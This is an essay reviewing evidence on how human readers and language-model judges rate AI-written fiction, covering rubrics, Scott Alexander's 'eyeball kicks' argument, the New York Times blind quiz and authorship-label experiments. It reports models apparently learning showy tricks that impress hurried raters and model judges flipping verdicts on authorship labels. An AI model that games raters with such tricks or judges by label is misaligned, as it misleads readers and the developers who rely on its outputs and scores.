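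A few lines of code could count exclamation marks, so this criterion didn't use the evaluator's ability to judge tone. The two passages about Ruth would tie on it because neither contains an exclamation mark. "Factuality" makes sense for a news summary but not for stories about invented people. One evaluator might take it to mean consistency with the original books, and another might give every story the same mark. A developer would see the resulting disagreement as a difference in taste.

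If the total score decides which text is labeled better, rules like these can also produce a label that contradicts the evaluator's own preference. A developer who recorded the overall preference separately could find those conflicts and fix the rule.

Sun thinks bad criteria are the easiest obstacle to remove, because AI companies could hire better experts to write the rubrics. She cites the Torrance Test of Creative Writing as a sign that this could work, and writes that both the experts and the language models reached a high level of consensus with it. However, the models' verdicts in that study had almost no correlation with the experts'. The study supports her view that experts can state good criteria but doesn't show that a model can apply them. Better rubrics also wouldn't address her two other explanations for bad machine prose: companies have other priorities, and models have no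 life experience to write from.

Sun also wrote a rubric that turned her habits as an editor into instructions for Claude. Claude used to tell her to remove casual language. With the rubric, it accepted slang as part of her voice and pointed out where her reporting was thin. She rates it as highly as many human editors she has worked with. This is one writer's opinion of a tool she built for herself. Flawed criteria also matter less in editing, where she can ignore a bad comment, than in training, where bad scores still shape the model.

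### Tricks that wear out

In "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, crammed its stories with "eyeball kicks", a term borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg for flashy phrases that impress a reader at once. Scott Alexander discussed the essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026 and gave examples from R1 and from an experimental OpenAI model for fiction. Many of the phrases join something abstract to something concrete, as when a jar of someone's laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards. Alexander also quotes the writer Coagulopath, who says that anyone who has seen about ten samples of R1's writing can recognise its style on sight.

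Alexander thinks these models learned a few superficial tricks that work on untrained readers, such as phrases that sound literary for the half-second before the reader notices that they mean little. He concedes that some of the phrases make sense, but says they grate when they appear every three sentences.

A label on one short text can't record that kind of irritation, just as the judge of story pairs couldn't penalise a repeated opening line. Suppose an image adds 1 point to a reader's enjoyment the first time, 0.5 the second, 0 the third, and half a point less each time after that. Ten raters who each read one story containing the image would record a total gain of 10 points, but one reader who read all ten stories would lose 12.5 points. A rater who labels hundreds of stories might tire of the image too, but the Bradley-Terry model gives each text a single score, regardless of what the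 rater read before it.

Developers could instead ask readers to compare two sets of ten stories, with each set written by a different model. They could also have a program count how often an image recurs across a model's output, once someone has decided what counts as the same image.

Alexander's explanation of what caused this style is mostly inference. He says only that both models were "likely" trained on ratings from people with minimal training. The same habits could have come from using a language model as the judge, or from imitating other showy prose. Alexander discusses an essay by a Kenyan writer whose teachers drilled pupils to open with a proverb and to replace "walked" with "strode purposefully", because examiners rewarded it. The comparison supports his view that pressure to impress a marker who reads quickly produces this style. But it also shows that people wrote this way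 before reward models existed, so one can't tell from the style alone how a developer trained a model.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides better evidence that trained and untrained readers respond differently. Three language models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers then compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. The table converts the published odds ratios for prompted models into percentages and gives the reported percentages for a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned on each author's complete works.

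| Readers | Chose the prompted model's text for quality | Chose the fine-tuned model's text for quality |
|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| 516 college-educated general readers | 57% | 70% |

The first column fits Alexander's account, but the general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers). Their slight preference for machine text is therefore an average over very different tastes. The tricks don't seem inevitable, since the second column shows that trained writers slightly preferred the machine's text after the model had learned from a single author.

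### One author and a model judge

An author on LessWrong, an online forum, ran a smaller comparison on his own essays, which he drafts with Claude. He had a model write five versions of a paragraph and asked a model judge to pick the best. He thought its choice was worse than the original. He then compared human-written text with a model's rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text 90% of the time, while the model judge preferred it 5% of the time.

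The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 85% of the pairs, which is far worse than chance. Meta's model judges showed a similar preference for machine-written sections of papers. The author notes that a developer can't fix this by picking the version the judge scores lowest. The judge may score human text below machine text because the human text is plainer, but the lowest-scoring of five machine drafts may be the most broken one.

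He had more success after splitting up the judgement. A program counted phrases from a fixed list of machine habits, and a panel of model critics each looked for one kind of flaw in the reasoning. A language model used their reports to revise the text over about six rounds. On 40 new paragraphs, he preferred the results to a single rewrite by a leading model, and preferred them to the human originals about half the time.

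He was the only judge, and he recognised some of the human paragraphs. He doesn't say how many pairs the 90% and 5% figures are based on. He also found the revised writing a bit flat.

### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a quiz that asked readers to choose between five short passages by well-known authors and five by Claude Opus 4.5. Blockchain.News' *NYT Blind Test Finds 54% Prefer AI Writing Over Human* (2026) traces the result to a post on X by Kevin Roose, who reported that 86,000 people had taken part and that 54% preferred the AI writing. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a forum post, gives later results for each pair.

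| Source of the human passage | Chose Claude's version |
|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |

Claude's average is 51%, or 48% without the Sagan passage. One commenter noticed that Claude's version of that passage, about calcium made in stars, echoes a more famous passage by Sagan. Claude's average was higher early on, at about 58% in the figures in Ludditus' *I might not be human, after all*. With tens of thousands of participants, chance can't explain a change of that size, so later participants probably differed from earlier ones or had already heard about the quiz. All the participants chose to take it, and having many of them doesn't make them typical readers.

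The choice of passages is another problem. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post, quotes the quiz's explanation that the AI chose "an existing piece of strong writing" and then wrote its own version. The blogger, who picked the human passage three times out of five, objects that some of the human passages aren't especially good. The blogger also objects that readers of modern American poetry would immediately recognise one of them, "The Fish", and for those readers the test is not blind.

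*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* reports that its author preferred the human passage every time, and that four friends who tried the quiz picked it three, three, three and four times. Claude's answer to Mantel is about a man whose letters have several meanings. The author complains that none of its seven sentences supports any other, while a commenter praised it because its own sentences have several meanings, as it says a letter can. Both readers' reasons could be turned into criteria, but the criteria would conflict.

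Such short excerpts also favour hints, because readers can't tell whether the writer planned to develop them. Claude's passage, which is about 70 words long, mentions a third meaning "hidden even from himself". Another commenter thought this could be an interesting idea in a story that developed it.

### Suspecting a machine

Readers may rate a text lower because they suspect a machine wrote it. *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, from Read Max, argues that this happens even in blind quizzes. On this account, people guess which passage is human and then prefer it, so the quiz measures their idea of what machine writing sounds like. If they guess wrong, they can end up preferring the machine text.

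To test the effect of belief about authorship, researchers need to change the label and keep the text the same. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write rival versions. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which passage better matched the named style. Some judged the passages without authorship labels, some with correct labels and some with the labels reversed.

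| Judges | Chose GPT-4's text, no labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People favour text that they believe a human wrote. However, participants who saw no labels and no mention of AI in the task still chose the machine's text slightly more often. So people can prefer machine text without being invited to guess the author, although some of these participants may have guessed anyway.

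Suspicion probably explains only part of the trained writers' dislike of prompted text. They chose it 27% of the time, 23 points below an even split. In the Queneau experiment, correct labels lowered people's choices by 7.5 points, and a suspicion should usually matter less than a label. But the comparison is rough, because that experiment asked about style rather than quality, and professional writers may resent machine text more than other people do.

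The writers' choices alone don't show whether they disliked clichés or clues to machine authorship. They were less likely to choose an excerpt the more confidently a detector identified it as machine-written. Fine-tuning removed most of this effect and cut the share of machine excerpts that the detector caught from 97% to 3%, but it removed clichés and clues to authorship together. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that stylistic features, mainly cliché density, accounted for about 16% of the relationship between the detector's confidence and the writers' choices before fine-tuning. Reversing the labels for trained writers and asking them about quality would be a more direct test.

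Authorship labels may matter less when readers see only one text. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) recruited 300 Americans online and analysed the answers of 254 who passed attention checks. Each read one of two stories of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. None of these differences is statistically significant. Compared with the human name, the effect of Claude's name could plausibly be anything from a penalty of about 0.6 points to a benefit of about 0.2.

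The labels had a much larger effect on how long people thought the story took to write, with typical estimates of 148 minutes for the supposed human and 6 for Claude. People who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more. They may have been rewarding effort, or assuming that a story they enjoyed had taken a long time to write. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one reader described a text as well written but lowered their evaluation after learning that AI had contributed 20% of it, because it now seemed to lack a soul.

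Labels affected the language models about two and a half times as much as they affected people, and they also changed how the models used criteria. In a second experiment, Haverals and Martin compared the reasons that 14 models gave for the same pair of texts under correct and reversed labels. When a model discussed clarity both times, its argument switched to favour the other text in 9% of cases, compared with 30% when it discussed keeping to a formal rule. One of the exercises bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version uses it nine times. The models in the first experiment chose that version 29% of the time when its label was correct and 64% of the time when the label said a human had written it. Some praised it for leaving the letter out, an error that a program that counts letters would avoid under either label.
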